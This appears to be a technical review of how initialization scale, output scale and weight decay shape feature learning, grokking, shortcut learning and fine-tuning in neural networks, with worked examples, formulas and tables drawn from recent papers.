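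They tested their approximation on small perceptrons, convolutional networks and attention models, trained with gradient descent, momentum and Adam. It matched training almost exactly when the initial weights had size 0.01 but differed visibly at 0.2, so it does not describe every standard initialization. For ordinary attention heads, the approximation contains only the value and output weights. The query and key weights, which determine where a head attends, enter only at fourth order, so a head with very small weights starts by averaging over its inputs. This suggests that features requiring selective attention tend to form later than features that an average can express.

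Rawal and DeWeese proved that several target features leave the first plateau together, which seems to contradict this staged picture. The results differ because the models differ in how many directions can grow at their own rates. In Rawal and DeWeese's fully connected network with one output, the correlation between inputs and labels is a single vector, and the network first grows along it. All the features share this growth, in proportions that the data and target determine. In Nam and colleagues' model, each feature has its own weights and can grow at its own rate. Linear networks with several outputs can also have several directions that grow separately. One drop in the loss therefore need not correspond to one new feature.

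### Grokking as a late exit from lazy training

With a large output scale, the question is when a network that already fits its data will begin to change its features. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, studied this in a task simple enough to analyse. The inputs have D independent Gaussian coordinates, each with variance 1/D, and the target is

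y = ½(β · x)²,

so it depends on only one direction, β. The network has one hidden layer of n neurons:

f(x) = (α/n) Σ φ(wᵢ · x), with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h².

Only the hidden weights wᵢ train. The number ε controls how much quadratic information the initial features carry. In a wide network, the initial tangent kernel is, apart from a factor due to the output scale,

K(x, x′) = x · x′ + ε²(x · x′)².

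A kernel method learns each eigenfunction of its kernel independently, and it needs roughly 1/λ examples to learn one with eigenvalue λ. Linear functions have eigenvalue 1/D. In their main text, Kumar and colleagues give 2ε/D² for quadratic functions, so a lazy network needs about D²/(2ε) examples to learn one. With D = 100 and ε = 0.25, that is 20,000. The derivation in their appendix gives 2ε²/D² instead, which follows from the kernel above and raises the number to 80,000. A network that learns features needs on the order of D examples, or about 100. These figures leave out constant factors, but the gap is large with either eigenvalue. With 1,000 examples, a lazy network should fail, while one that learns features may succeed.

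A network that starts lazy first fits the linear functions that its kernel favours. Because the target has no linear part, this captures only chance patterns in the training set, and the test loss rises. Later, the hidden weights align with β, and the linear contributions of different neurons cancel. Kumar and colleagues confirmed this order by splitting the test loss exactly into three parts: the error in the overall size of the weights, their misalignment with β, and the leftover linear part. In one run, alignment began to improve after about 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, and the test loss then fell.

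They conclude that grokking occurs under three conditions:

- The main eigenvectors of the initial kernel are poorly aligned with the labels.
- The data set is large enough for the network to generalize eventually, but not so large that training and test loss fall together.
- Training starts in the lazy regime.

To test the last condition, they varied α, correcting the initial output and the learning rate as Chizat and colleagues did. With a small α, the test loss fell without a delay. The delay lengthened steadily as α grew, and at very large α the final test loss stayed high because the network remained close to the kernel solution. Larger initial weights had the same effect, as expected, because scaling the weights is equivalent to scaling the output.

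As expected, with 50 examples the network never generalized, with 120 it grokked, and with 500 the training and test losses fell together. To vary the alignment, Kumar and colleagues replaced the labels with eigenvectors of the initial kernel. The network generalized at once on the first eigenvector, grokked on the 70th and failed on the 100th. A smaller ε also lengthened the delay but lowered the final test loss. The researchers attribute this to the network having to replace its poor initial features.

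These results suggest computing yᵀK⁻¹y before training, where y is the vector of training labels and K is the initial kernel on the training inputs. Near the kernel limit, this is about the squared distance that the weights must travel to fit the labels. If it is large, the linear approximation is likely to break down and the features to change. It does not predict when they will change, and Kumar and colleagues have no formula for how long grokking takes.

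The effect of α also appeared in their experiments on other tasks. Earlier work had produced grokking on MNIST by enlarging the initial weights. Kumar and colleagues kept those weights and removed the delay by reducing α to 0.0001. They also varied α in a one-layer transformer trained with cross-entropy loss and AdamW on modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. The delay almost vanished at α = 0.15 and grew at larger values.

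The transformer result is weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the model still grokked later even though its loss quickly diverged from that of a linearized copy. Kumar and colleagues therefore regard the move from lazy to rich training as sufficient for delayed feature learning, but not necessary. Changing α reliably changes the delay in their experiments, but a delay alone doesn't show that a network began in the lazy regime.

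### Weight norm and weight decay

Before this account, most explanations of grokking focused on the weight norm, the overall size of the weights. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) describes two. In the first, by Liu and colleagues, the network generalizes once its weight norm enters a favourable range. In the second, by Varma and colleagues, the network finds a solution that generalizes and is more "efficient", meaning it can produce the same outputs with smaller weights. Weight decay can then shrink the weights without harming accuracy. The two accounts disagree on whether smaller weights cause generalization or follow from it.

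Grokking doesn't always require the weight norm to fall. Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. It grokked while its weight norm increased, and the same happened in the polynomial task. The researchers argue that large initial weights matter because they make training lazy.

Weight decay can still trigger late feature learning. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, join the two explanations. They study gradient flow with a small weight decay λ:

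dw/dt = −∇Loss(w) − λw.

Training provably has two phases as the weight decay strength λ approaches zero. The weights first follow almost the same path as they would without weight decay, until they reach a solution that fits the data. After a time of order 1/λ, they drift along the set of such solutions in the direction that reduces their norm. If the first solution was lazy, this drift can move the network to a rich one.

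In the diagonal linear network from earlier, f(x) = Σ(uᵢ² − vᵢ²)xᵢ, weight decay shrinks each product uᵢvᵢ as a²e^(−2λt), whereas without it the product stays at its initial value a². Once the network has fitted the data, its solution is therefore close to the one it would have reached from the smaller initial scale a·e^(−λt).

Suppose the network trains on the single input (2, 1) with target 2, starting from a = 10. It fits this example within about 0.01 time units. The next table shows its output over time on a new input, (0, 1), for which the smallest-L1 solution gives 0.

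| Time | Effective initial scale | Output on (2, 1) | Output on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after fitting | 10 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 2.3/λ | 1 | 2 | 0.39 |
| 3.5/λ | 0.32 | 2 | 0.26 |
| 4.6/λ | 0.1 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 6.9/λ | 0.01 | 2 | 0.01 |

With λ = 0.001, almost nothing visible happens for 2,300 time units, and then the output on the new input changes substantially. This looks like grokking if the target depends only on the first coordinate, but the same drift makes the network worse if the target depends on both.

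Boursier and colleagues found similar delays in larger models. In one experiment, they hid half the entries of a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3, which three patterns are enough to describe. The model quickly fitted the visible entries with a more complex matrix. Under weight decay, all but three of its patterns then faded, and it recovered the hidden entries. A two-layer ReLU network with 100 neurons and ten training points also fitted its data early and generalized much later, although the theorem requires smoother functions than ReLU. The theorem also excludes classifiers that can separate their training data perfectly, because their weights would grow forever without weight decay. It doesn't prove that the test loss improves, which depends on whether the solutions with smaller weights match the target.

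Boursier and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, grokking in regression requires weight decay. The polynomial experiments only seem to contradict this. Their training loss was low but not zero when the features formed, so the remaining error still produced gradients that could change the weights. With zero training loss and no weight decay, gradient flow would stop. Classifiers that use cross-entropy can keep changing without weight decay because their loss never quite reaches zero. Boursier and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the transition tends to be later and less sharp in that case.

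Kumar and colleagues showed that α and weight decay have opposing effects in the modular-addition transformer. With α = 0.5 and a weight decay of 1, the model grokked after a long delay. Raising the weight decay to 5 removed the delay, and also raising α to 1.4 brought it back.

The theory also gives a rough guide to how long a run must be. A time of 1/λ corresponds to about 1/(ηλ) steps of gradient descent, where η is the learning rate. The theorem doesn't cover AdamW, but the estimate may be useful there too, because AdamW shrinks the weights at the same rate per step. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the estimate is 10,000 steps. In the diagonal network, the main change came only after two to five times the estimated time. A run that stops soon after fitting its data may therefore miss any change that weight decay would cause.

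Smaller weights may also help by making each update relatively larger. With suitable normalization layers, a network's output does not depend on the overall size of its weights, so the effective learning rate under Adam is η divided by the weight norm. Lyle and colleagues tested this in a one-block transformer on addition modulo 117, using 20% of all pairs for training. They rescaled the weights to their initial norm after updates and controlled the learning rate directly. Raising the learning rate could trigger grokking at any point in training, and the rates that did so also made the hidden representations change faster. This suggests weight decay promotes feature learning partly by raising the effective learning rate.

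### Feature learning while the loss is flat

In the chain of three weights, the weights grew tenfold before the loss changed by 1%. Similarly, when Atanasov and colleagues varied the output scale, the last hidden layer began to match the labels during the initial plateau. A more recent result shows that features can form almost completely before the loss falls.

*Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (Kumar, 2026; not the Kumar of the grokking study) examined Muon, an optimizer that adjusts each gradient matrix so that step length does not depend on the gradient's size. The hidden weights can therefore keep moving at full speed even when they have little influence on the loss. The experiments used an exact form of Muon without momentum and computed each gradient on the full training set.

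To measure features, Kumar used the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input to find the input directions to which the output was most sensitive. The target came from a teacher network that used only a few input directions, so Kumar could check whether the trained network had found them. This measure does not account for the size of the output, which may be wrong even when the directions are right.

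Kumar proved this for an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network with a sufficiently small output multiplier. The network's most sensitive directions come to match the teacher's exactly while the loss is still within 1% of its initial value, and the loss falls only later. The proof also requires many more input dimensions than teacher directions.

Experiments on finite networks covered 33 combinations of teacher and training settings. The loss alternated between two values from one step to the next for thousands of steps. In some runs, its average stayed flat or rose while the features continued to improve. During the second half of training, the worst-learned teacher direction was still improving in 29 of the 33 combinations. In three combinations with at least 16 teacher directions, that direction remained largely unlearned.

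The learned directions were also useful for prediction. Kumar projected the hidden weights onto the network's most sensitive directions and refitted the output layer. In the six clearest cases, the training loss during the plateau was about 5 to 11 times the loss after these two steps. The projection also changes the hidden features, so the output layer may not have been the only thing keeping the loss high.

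In deeper networks, Kumar could produce or remove the plateau by choosing which layers to freeze. When only the first layer trained, the average loss stayed within 5% in almost all runs while the alignment of its features rose substantially. In eight-layer networks, letting the later layers train slowly lowered the loss by 8 to 14%. However, momentum and the approximation used in practical versions of Muon disrupted the combination of flat loss and improving features in these deep networks. There is also little evidence from transformers, so it is unclear how often features improve while the loss stays flat in ordinary language-model training.

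When the loss is flat, the network may have stopped learning, it may be building features that don't yet affect its predictions, or it may have already fitted the training data and be drifting towards another solution. A researcher who dates the start of feature learning by a drop in the loss will place it too late in the second case and may miss it entirely in the third. Either error could keep them from intervening before an unwanted feature forms.

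The onset time should therefore be measured from the hidden representations. Lyle and colleagues use two measures that don't require knowing the correct features. One tracks how the similarities between inputs change between checkpoints, after adjusting for overall size. The other counts how many ReLU neurons switch between active and inactive on a fixed set of inputs. Refitting the output layer at each checkpoint also tests whether the new features are useful. Early checkpoints need to be frequent because much of the change may occur before it is visible in the loss.

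The choice of threshold can also create an apparent delay. In one regression task, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it fell within a fixed distance of the target. In the same run, some distances produced a large late jump in test accuracy and others did not, even though the training and test losses fell together throughout. An onset time is more trustworthy if it comes from a continuous measure and shifts only slightly when the threshold changes.

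## Which rule the network learns: shortcut or intended

The features that form first are often the easiest to learn, which may not be the intended ones. In the diagonal linear network from earlier, f(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, swapping the two inputs of the single training example changes it to (1, 2) with label 2. Lazy training then reaches the smallest-L2 solution, (0.4, 0.8), and rich training approaches the smallest-L1 solution, (0, 1). Suppose one of the inputs is a shortcut whose sign flips at test time, while the correct output is still 2.

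| | Coefficients | Output if the second input flips | Output if the first input flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy limit | (0.4, 0.8) | −1.2 | 1.2 |
| Initial weights of 0.1 | (0.10, 0.95) | −1.8 | 1.8 |
| Rich limit | (0, 1) | −2 | 2 |

Rich training concentrates on the second input because that input is larger, so a smaller coefficient is enough to fit the label. This removes the error when the second input is the intended feature and the first is the shortcut. If the second input is the shortcut, every solution has the wrong sign, and rich training makes the error worse.

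The network can learn different rules only because more than one fits the training data exactly. Adding a second example, (1, −2) with label 2, makes (2, 0) the only exact fit, whatever the initial weights.

### Composing operations or memorizing pairs

A similar question arises when transformers have to combine operations. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences in which two symbols follow a number between 20 and 99. The four possible symbols mean "add 5", "add 1", "subtract 2" and "subtract 8", and the label is normally the result of applying both operations to the number. Of the 16 ordered pairs, 14 had correct labels. For "subtract 2, subtract 8", the researchers set the label to the number minus 6 instead of minus 10. They left the reverse pair, "subtract 8, subtract 2", out of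 training.

A network can handle the missing pair by composing the two operations, which turns 50 into 40, or by copying the answer for the mirror-image pair, which gives 44. Networks with small initial weights learned to compose, and those with larger ones learned to copy. With even larger weights, deep models did badly even on the pairs they had trained on. For each of three seeds, the researchers tried nine learning rates and kept the highest accuracy for each rule, so the results show which rule a network could learn at a given initialization scale, but not how often it would learn it. GPT-2 showed the same trend over four runs.

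In a two-layer model that composes, the first attention layer brings the number to each symbol separately, and the second combines the results. In a model that copies, the first layer merges the two symbols, which loses their order, and the later layers look up the answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that small weights favour composing because the network has to grow its weights to fit the data, and the four operations needed for composing require less weight growth than the ten pair rules needed for copying. It is plausible that the copying networks were lazy, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure the tangent kernel to confirm this.

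The paper's terms, "reasoning" for composing and "memorizing" for copying, make copying sound worse than it is. Addition gives the same result in either order, so all the other pairs in the training data have the same answers as their mirror images. The training data therefore support copying without exception. The experiment shows that the initialization scale can determine which of two rules the network learns when both fit the data, but it is less clear that the rule learned from small initial weights is the better inference.

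Smaller initial weights also improved generalization on three language and reasoning benchmarks, SCAN, COGS and PrOntoQA. On COGS, with 20,000 training examples, networks with smaller and larger initial weights both scored above 99% on ordinary test data but differed considerably on new kinds of sentence. But Zhang and colleagues increased the weight decay whenever they reduced the initial weights, so these experiments don't separate the two effects. In the main task, raising the learning rate or the weight decay within a certain range also favoured composing.

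The initialization scale in these experiments is defined by an exponent on fan-in, so copying the settings to another width changes the size of the weights relative to the standard initialization. On PrOntoQA, the "large" scale was the standard one, fan-in to the power −0.5, and the small scale was fan-in to the power −0.7. With 256 inputs, the small weights are a third of the standard size, but with 4,096 inputs they are less than a fifth.

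### When weight decay matters

Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, used a related task to test when during training weight decay influences whether the network learns the shortcut or the intended rule. Each of eight symbols stands for a fixed random reshuffling of 16 items, and the network has to apply two of these reshufflings in turn to a given item. The order usually matters here, so copying the answer for the reversed pair would not work. Ali trained two-layer transformers on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs and tested them on the other 19.

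Most runs used weight decay for only 5,000 of their 20,000 steps, at four times the strength of the constant version, so that the total amount of weight decay was the same. The table gives averages over three or four seeds.

| Steps with weight decay | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| 0 to 5,000 | 15% |
| 100 to 5,100 | 61% |
| 400 to 5,400 | 93% |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 93% |
| 15,000 to 20,000 | 74% |
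| All, at a quarter of the strength | 91% |

The critical window that Ali describes as sharp is sharp only at its start. Weight decay worked well when it began anywhere from step 400 to step 12,500, and it still helped in the last quarter of training.

To explain the result, Ali analyses a simplified linear model with two paths to the answer. One is a lookup table with separate entries for each pair, and its learning speed does not depend on the initialization scale. The other is a rule shared by all pairs. This rule is a product of two matrices, so its learning speed is proportional to the square of the initialization scale, and halving the initial weights makes it four times slower. The table therefore fits the data first. Weight decay then shrinks the table's entries, errors reappear, and the shared rule learns from them. If weight decay ends before the table has formed, it shrinks both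 paths equally and changes nothing.

This does not explain why weight decay fails when applied in steps 0 to 5,000. Ali estimates that the table forms within 200 to 500 steps, so most of that period lies inside the predicted window. Weight decay worked when applied in steps 400 to 5,400, and the two periods share 4,600 steps. Perhaps strong weight decay at the start does lasting harm. Constant weight decay at three quarters of the windowed strength reached only 28%, so a strength that works for a limited time can be too high for a whole run. Ali's conclusion that early weight decay has no effect is therefore doubtful.

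The strength of the weight decay is also unclear. The published update rule multiplies the weight decay by the learning rate of 0.003, which would shrink the weights by only about 6% over a whole window. That seems too little to raise accuracy from 15% to 93%, so the code may have applied a stronger decay than the formula implies. This is worth checking before trying to reproduce the experiment.

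The window did not appear in two other tasks. In a grokking task, addition modulo 67, networks generalized after about 700 steps with constant weight decay and after about 3,500 when weight decay was applied only from 10% to 60% of training. Some of that delay may be due to the later start. On SCAN, no schedule produced a single fully correct test sequence, so there was no successful solution that timing could favor. In four-layer networks on the original task, the middle windows still did best, but they averaged only about 50% and varied widely between seeds.

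Ali also found that smaller initial weights made success less reliable. With weight decay in a suitable range, all 12 seeds exceeded 50% accuracy on new pairs at 0.7 and at 1.1 times the standard initialization scale, but only 8 of 12 did at half the standard scale. Zhang and colleagues recommend small weights, and a difference in method may explain the apparent conflict. They kept the best of nine learning rates, which hides failed runs, while Ali used a single learning rate and a fixed number of steps. Small weights may make the composing solution possible but leave too few steps to reach it.

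### Two ways to sort a list

The balance between layers can determine which rule a network learns, even when the overall scale hardly changes. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer and no positional information to sort lists of 16 different numbers. All of the models learned to sort lists of that length perfectly.

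With the second attention layer switched off, some models still sorted perfectly, and the others failed on almost every list. Only the models that needed both attention layers could sort much longer lists.

The difference comes from numbers that are close together. If the numbers range from 1 to 256, neighbours in a sorted list of 16 are about 15 apart on average, but in a list of 128 they are about 2 apart. One-stage models spread their attention over several nearby candidates and fail on runs of consecutive numbers, even in short lists. Such runs are so rare in random lists of 16 that they barely affect the training loss. In two-stage models, the first layer mostly handles small gaps and the second handles large ones. The first layer also seems to give the second a rough upper limit for the next number, which narrows its search.

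With numbers up to 128 and 100 seeds per setting, slightly different initial weights were enough to select either solution:

| First layer's initial scale | Second layer's initial scale | Two-stage models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |

Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the layer with larger weights develops first. If the first layer solves the task alone, little error remains to train the second. All of these weights are far below the standard size, so both kinds of model were probably in the rich regime. A researcher who only checks whether a run is lazy or rich would miss this effect.

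Using both layers is not always better. Among models of the same architecture trained to find the smallest number in a list, one-stage models performed better on long lists. Two-stage models did poorly when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists get longer.

Small changes to the architecture also affected which sorting method the models learned. Widening the embeddings from 32 to 80 dimensions reduced the share of two-stage sorting models from 100% to zero. In one comparison, every model with two heads per layer used a single stage and still sorted long lists correctly. Someone who had studied only the one-head version might have concluded that one-stage sorting always fails on long lists.

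### Why networks learn shortcuts

In the experiments above, the competing rules fitted the training data equally well. A real shortcut often fails on some training examples, and networks may rely on it anyway. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how reliably a feature predicts the label from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. In data sets built for the paper, the intended feature predicted the label 90% of the time. The shortcut did so 85% of the time but had 64 times the amplitude. ReLU networks relied on the shortcut more than the statistically best classifier would. This excess reliance grew with depth and was small in linear networks. These results are averages over ten runs.

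The bias toward more available features persists under lazy training. Hermann and colleagues analysed very wide two-layer networks using a fixed tangent kernel. They found that with ReLU neurons and equally predictive features, the solution is more sensitive to the more available feature. A large enough difference in availability can outweigh a difference in predictiveness. The proof approximates the kernel by a quadratic function, and the two sensitivities differ only from the ninth derivative onwards, so the proof gives the direction of the bias but little idea of its size.

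The same analysis finds no bias in linear networks, but this depends on how one measures bias. In the opening example, the lazy solution is linear in its inputs, yet 1.6 of its output comes from the larger input and only 0.4 from the smaller one. A linear model can correct for such differences in size when it has thousands of varied examples, but not when it has only one.

The bias also occurs in image classifiers. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label. The network relied too much on the larger shape, even when that shape's colour was the less reliable guide. In photographs of birds, showing less of the background improved accuracy on birds pictured against a misleading one.

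A fixed kernel cannot explain how one feature delays another during training. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that such a delay occurs in a parity task. Each input has d bits, and the label depends on whether the first two bits differ. A third bit matches the label in all but a fraction p of examples. Their proof covers a two-layer ReLU network with small initial weights, trained on fresh examples with binary cross-entropy.

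The third bit predicts the label on its own, so the network learns it faster at first. Each feature's growth rate has one part proportional to the feature's current size and one constant part, and the constant part is roughly √d times as large for the shortcut. Once the network uses the shortcut, its errors on most examples become small, and so do the gradients that would lead it to learn the two-bit rule. If p shrinks quickly enough as d grows, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut works and to 0% on the exceptions. This holds even after training on about as many examples as the network would need to learn the two-bit rule without the shortcut.

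The outlook is better when the share of exceptions stays constant. The shortcut then stops growing once the network's confidence in it matches its reliability. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse this case with an idealized single neuron, in which the intended feature keeps growing at the rate

R = 2p(1 − p) · log((1 − p)/p).

If the intended feature starts at a size of 0.001, the formula gives the following times for it to overtake the shortcut. One time unit is 1/η steps, where η is the learning rate.

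| Share of exceptions | Growth rate R | Time to overtake |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 18 |
| 1% | 0.091 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 571 |

The network thus needs about 31 times as long when there are a hundredth as many exceptions. In simulations, whole networks also learned the two-bit rule when exceptions were common enough, but there is still no proof for this case.

The shortcut's complexity also affects the delay. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained two-layer networks on data with two parity rules, an intended rule and a shortcut, repeating each setting 30 times. Simpler shortcuts generally delayed the intended rule more, but even a shortcut almost as complex as the intended rule caused some delay. The strength of the shortcut's correlation with the label mattered little below a threshold, but above it the delay rose steeply. According to their analysis, once the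 network has learned a shortcut that works for a share q of the examples, the gradient towards the intended rule falls to 4q(1 − q) times its normal size, which is 36% for a shortcut that works 90% of the time and about 4% for one that works 99% of the time. Even at 99%, their networks eventually learned the intended rule.

Networks can learn the shortcut and the intended rule together, rather than the shortcut first. Qiu and colleagues observed this with "staircase" functions, which a network can learn one term at a time. This is a problem for methods that stop training early, treat the model's mistakes as exceptions to the shortcut, and give those examples more weight. On the staircase task and a harder image task, the examples that such methods selected overlapped poorly with the real exceptions.

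In both studies, largely separate groups of neurons came to represent the shortcut and the intended feature, and strong shortcuts remained after the network had learned the intended rule. Qiu and colleagues reduced the network's reliance on the shortcut by retraining the output layer on balanced data. Good behaviour on the exceptions is therefore weak evidence that a network no longer represents the shortcut, and later training could make it rely on the shortcut again.

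### Whether richer training is better

Richer training does not always lead to better rules, so one cannot simply make α as small as the compute budget allows. Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, found that it can fail to improve even ordinary test accuracy. They trained VGG and ResNet image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with many combinations of output scale and learning rate, and included only settings in which all three seeds exceeded 99% training accuracy.

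An intermediate output scale α was best for every architecture tested. For one network on CIFAR-100, reducing α from 1 to 1/16 raised the best test accuracy from 53.57% to 59.76%, but values below the best α lowered it again. Longer training did not help these networks, because they had already passed their peak accuracy. On generated pictures of dogs, choosing the right α helped more when the images were more varied. Since α here multiplies the output of an ordinary network, not one under μP, 1/16 may not suit a network of another width.

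The explanation comes from a two-layer ReLU network that separates two noisy clusters. When the initial weights are small, the neurons first align with directions determined by the training examples. Very small initial weights let this alignment go too far, which harms accuracy on new data. With large initial weights, the network instead overfits the noise in individual examples.

This fits the view of Atanasov and colleagues that a very small α does harm mainly when a network sees the same examples repeatedly.

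Yeom and colleagues tested on images from the same source as the training images, so their results do not show which α reduces reliance on shortcuts. The α that gives the best accuracy on such images could be a poor choice for avoiding misgeneralization or for studying it.

### From small tasks to the goals of large models

The sorting experiment is good evidence that training performance alone does not show what a network has learned. Every model had the same architecture and data and performed perfectly at the training length, yet a 30% change in one layer's initial weights raised the share of two-stage models from 26% to 100%. Large models probably have the same ambiguity, since they can represent many more rules that fit the same data.

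Predicting which rule a large model will learn is much harder. Small initial weights favoured composing in Zhang and colleagues' experiments but made it less reliable in Ali's. Using both layers helped with sorting but hurt performance on finding a minimum, and adding a second attention head removed the failure. If such small changes can reverse a result, there is little basis for expecting a particular initialization to lead a large model to learn the intended goal.

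These experiments also differ in how closely they resemble misgeneralization. A network that answers 44 instead of 40 is competently following another rule, and so is one that follows the third bit in the parity task. A sorting model that fails on long lists is just making mistakes, which is a capability failure under Shah and colleagues' definition. It provides little evidence about which goal an agent would pursue.

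None of these networks plans or acts over time, either. Experiments on them show that the rule a network learns can depend on initialization, but an agent's goal would have to guide many different actions. The CoinRun agents are closer to that case. Moving the coin in 2% of their training levels helped greatly, which fits the theory that a constant share of exceptions lets a network eventually learn the intended rule. For a large model, the size of the initial weights may therefore matter less than how often training includes situations where the intended goal and the alternatives call for different actions. If training never includes such situations, the shortcut theory gives no reason to expect the model to learn the intended goal rather than an alternative.

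Zhang and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is its reliance on synthetic data, and Gatmiry and colleagues leave open whether the random seed affects which solution a larger model learns from natural data. Developers usually train large language models towards particular behaviour only after pretraining, when the weights already encode many features. Pretraining may therefore have made a shortcut easy to use, whatever the scale of the original random weights.

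## Fine-tuning a pretrained model

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model, usually on a much smaller data set. The starting point w₀ of the linear expansion is then the pretrained weights instead of random numbers. Lazy fine-tuning still cannot build new features, but it is much less limited than lazy training from scratch because the fixed features it reweights were learned in pretraining.

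### Why a short fine-tune can be nearly linear

In the two-weight model from earlier, f = u² − v², training from a = 0.1 to a target of 1 multiplied the kernel by fifty. If fine-tuning then moves the target from 1 to 1.1, each weight changes by about 5% and the kernel rises from 4.0 to 4.4, so this second stage is close to lazy even though the first was rich. If the new target is −1 instead, u and v have to swap sizes. The kernel falls to 0.08 along the way and then recovers to 4.0, so comparing the kernel only at the start and end of fine-tuning would not reveal the change.

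In the rough test by Chizat and colleagues, a small value of κ indicates lazy training. κ was 25 for the original run. It is 1 when the new target is −1, but only 0.05 when the new target is 1.1. Fine-tuning tends to be lazy when the pretrained model already almost solves the task, because the initial error is small.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, made a similar argument for language models. For example, one can classify a film review by adding "It was" to the end and comparing the probabilities that the model gives to "great" and "terrible" as the next word. This prompt turns the task into word prediction, which the model was pretrained to do. They proved that fine-tuning with such a prompt can follow a fixed kernel as the width grows, provided that an infinitely wide pretrained model would solve the prompted task perfectly.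 A new output layer with random weights violates this condition, because its initial error is large at any width.

"A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning" reports experiments on 14 language tasks, in which the kernel method performed well only with a meaningful prompt. When the method performed well, fine-tuning often behaved as the kernel predicted, but not on every task. The paper's kernel for Adam also describes only the early part of training.

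Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, added a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights. They compared the fine-tuned network with its linearized copy on RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weight matrices and trains small additions to them. These are their results for classifying the sentiment of sentences:

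| Penalty strength | Distance moved by the weights | Divergence from the linearized copy | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 89.3% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 91.2% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 92.8% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 0.58 | 92.4% |
| 0 | 2.52 | 0.54 | 91.6% |

A strong penalty brought the two models closer together, but they still differed considerably. If the divergence uses natural logarithms, a value of 0.55 is roughly the divergence between a 97% prediction and a 50% one. The divergence was smaller, between 0.11 and 0.21, on a task about grammatical acceptability. The theoretical limit on the gap also grows with training time, so it is tighter for short fine-tunes than for long ones.

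*Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) treats the linear approximation as empirically supported for pretrained language models, but the theorem it cites covers only infinitely wide networks with random initial weights and squared error. It is reasonable to guess at first that a short fine-tuning run on a well-prompted task will stay close to the linear approximation. This guess needs to be checked by comparing the fine-tuned model with a copy linearized at the pretrained weights.

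### How the original scales affect fine-tuning

The random weights from before pretraining can still affect fine-tuning. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, worked out their effect in a version of the diagonal linear network. Each input coordinate, or feature, has an input weight and an output weight on each of two paths, one positive and one negative. After pretraining, they set both input weights for each feature to their sum and every output weight to a fixed size γ, so that the two paths cancel and the output returns to zero. They then fine-tune on a second task.

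Among the coefficients that fit the new data exactly, fine-tuning reaches those with the lowest total cost. The cost of each coefficient z depends on a quantity s for that coordinate:

s = 2c(1 + ρ)(1 + √(1 + (β/c)²)) + γ².

Here β is the coordinate's coefficient after pretraining, and c is the overall scale of the original weights. The relative scale ρ runs from −1, where only the output weights start above zero, to 1, where only the input weights do. When s is large compared with z, the penalty is about z²/(2s), so features with a larger s are penalized less. When s is small, the total penalty is close to the L1 norm, which favours solutions that use few features.

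The next table applies the formula, with γ = 0, to two features that have a coefficient of 1 in fine-tuning. One also had a coefficient of 1 in pretraining, and the other had 0. The exponent describes how quickly the penalty on the pretrained feature grows with its coefficient. An exponent near 2 is typical of the L2 norm, and one near 1 of the L1 norm.

| Original scales | Cost of a new feature relative to a pretrained one | Exponent | Nearest regime |
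|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.001, ρ = 1 | 21 | 1.96 | Lazy, reuses pretrained features |
| c = 0.001, ρ = −0.9 | 3.9 | 1.43 | Rich, reuses pretrained features |
| c = 0.001, ρ = −0.9999 | 1.7 | 1.11 | Rich, largely ignores pretraining |
| c = 100, ρ = 0 | 1.0 | 2.00 | Lazy, ignores pretraining |

A large γ also leads to the last regime, in which pretraining does not help. The other three regimes involve a trade-off. Anguita and colleagues proved that no setting gives both the strongest reuse of pretrained features and the strongest preference for few features.

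The best regime depends on how the pretraining and fine-tuning tasks overlap. In the simulations, pretraining used 10% of the coordinates. Lowering ρ increased the error when fine-tuning used the same coordinates, but reduced it when fine-tuning used only a tenth of them, because the network could more easily drop the rest. If pretraining had too little data to find the right coefficients, a negative ρ could help even when the tasks overlapped fully, because it allowed fine-tuning to correct the coefficients.

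In this model, the relative scale does not affect which function pretraining learns, so two pretrained networks with identical outputs can respond differently to the same fine-tune. Part of this effect arises because the model merges its two paths by adding their input weights, a step that ordinary fine-tuning does not have. With c = 0.001, ρ = −0.9 and β = 1, the gradient-flow equations give the two input weights final values of about 0.85 and −0.53. Their sum is only about 0.32, and this small weight makes fine-tuning richer.

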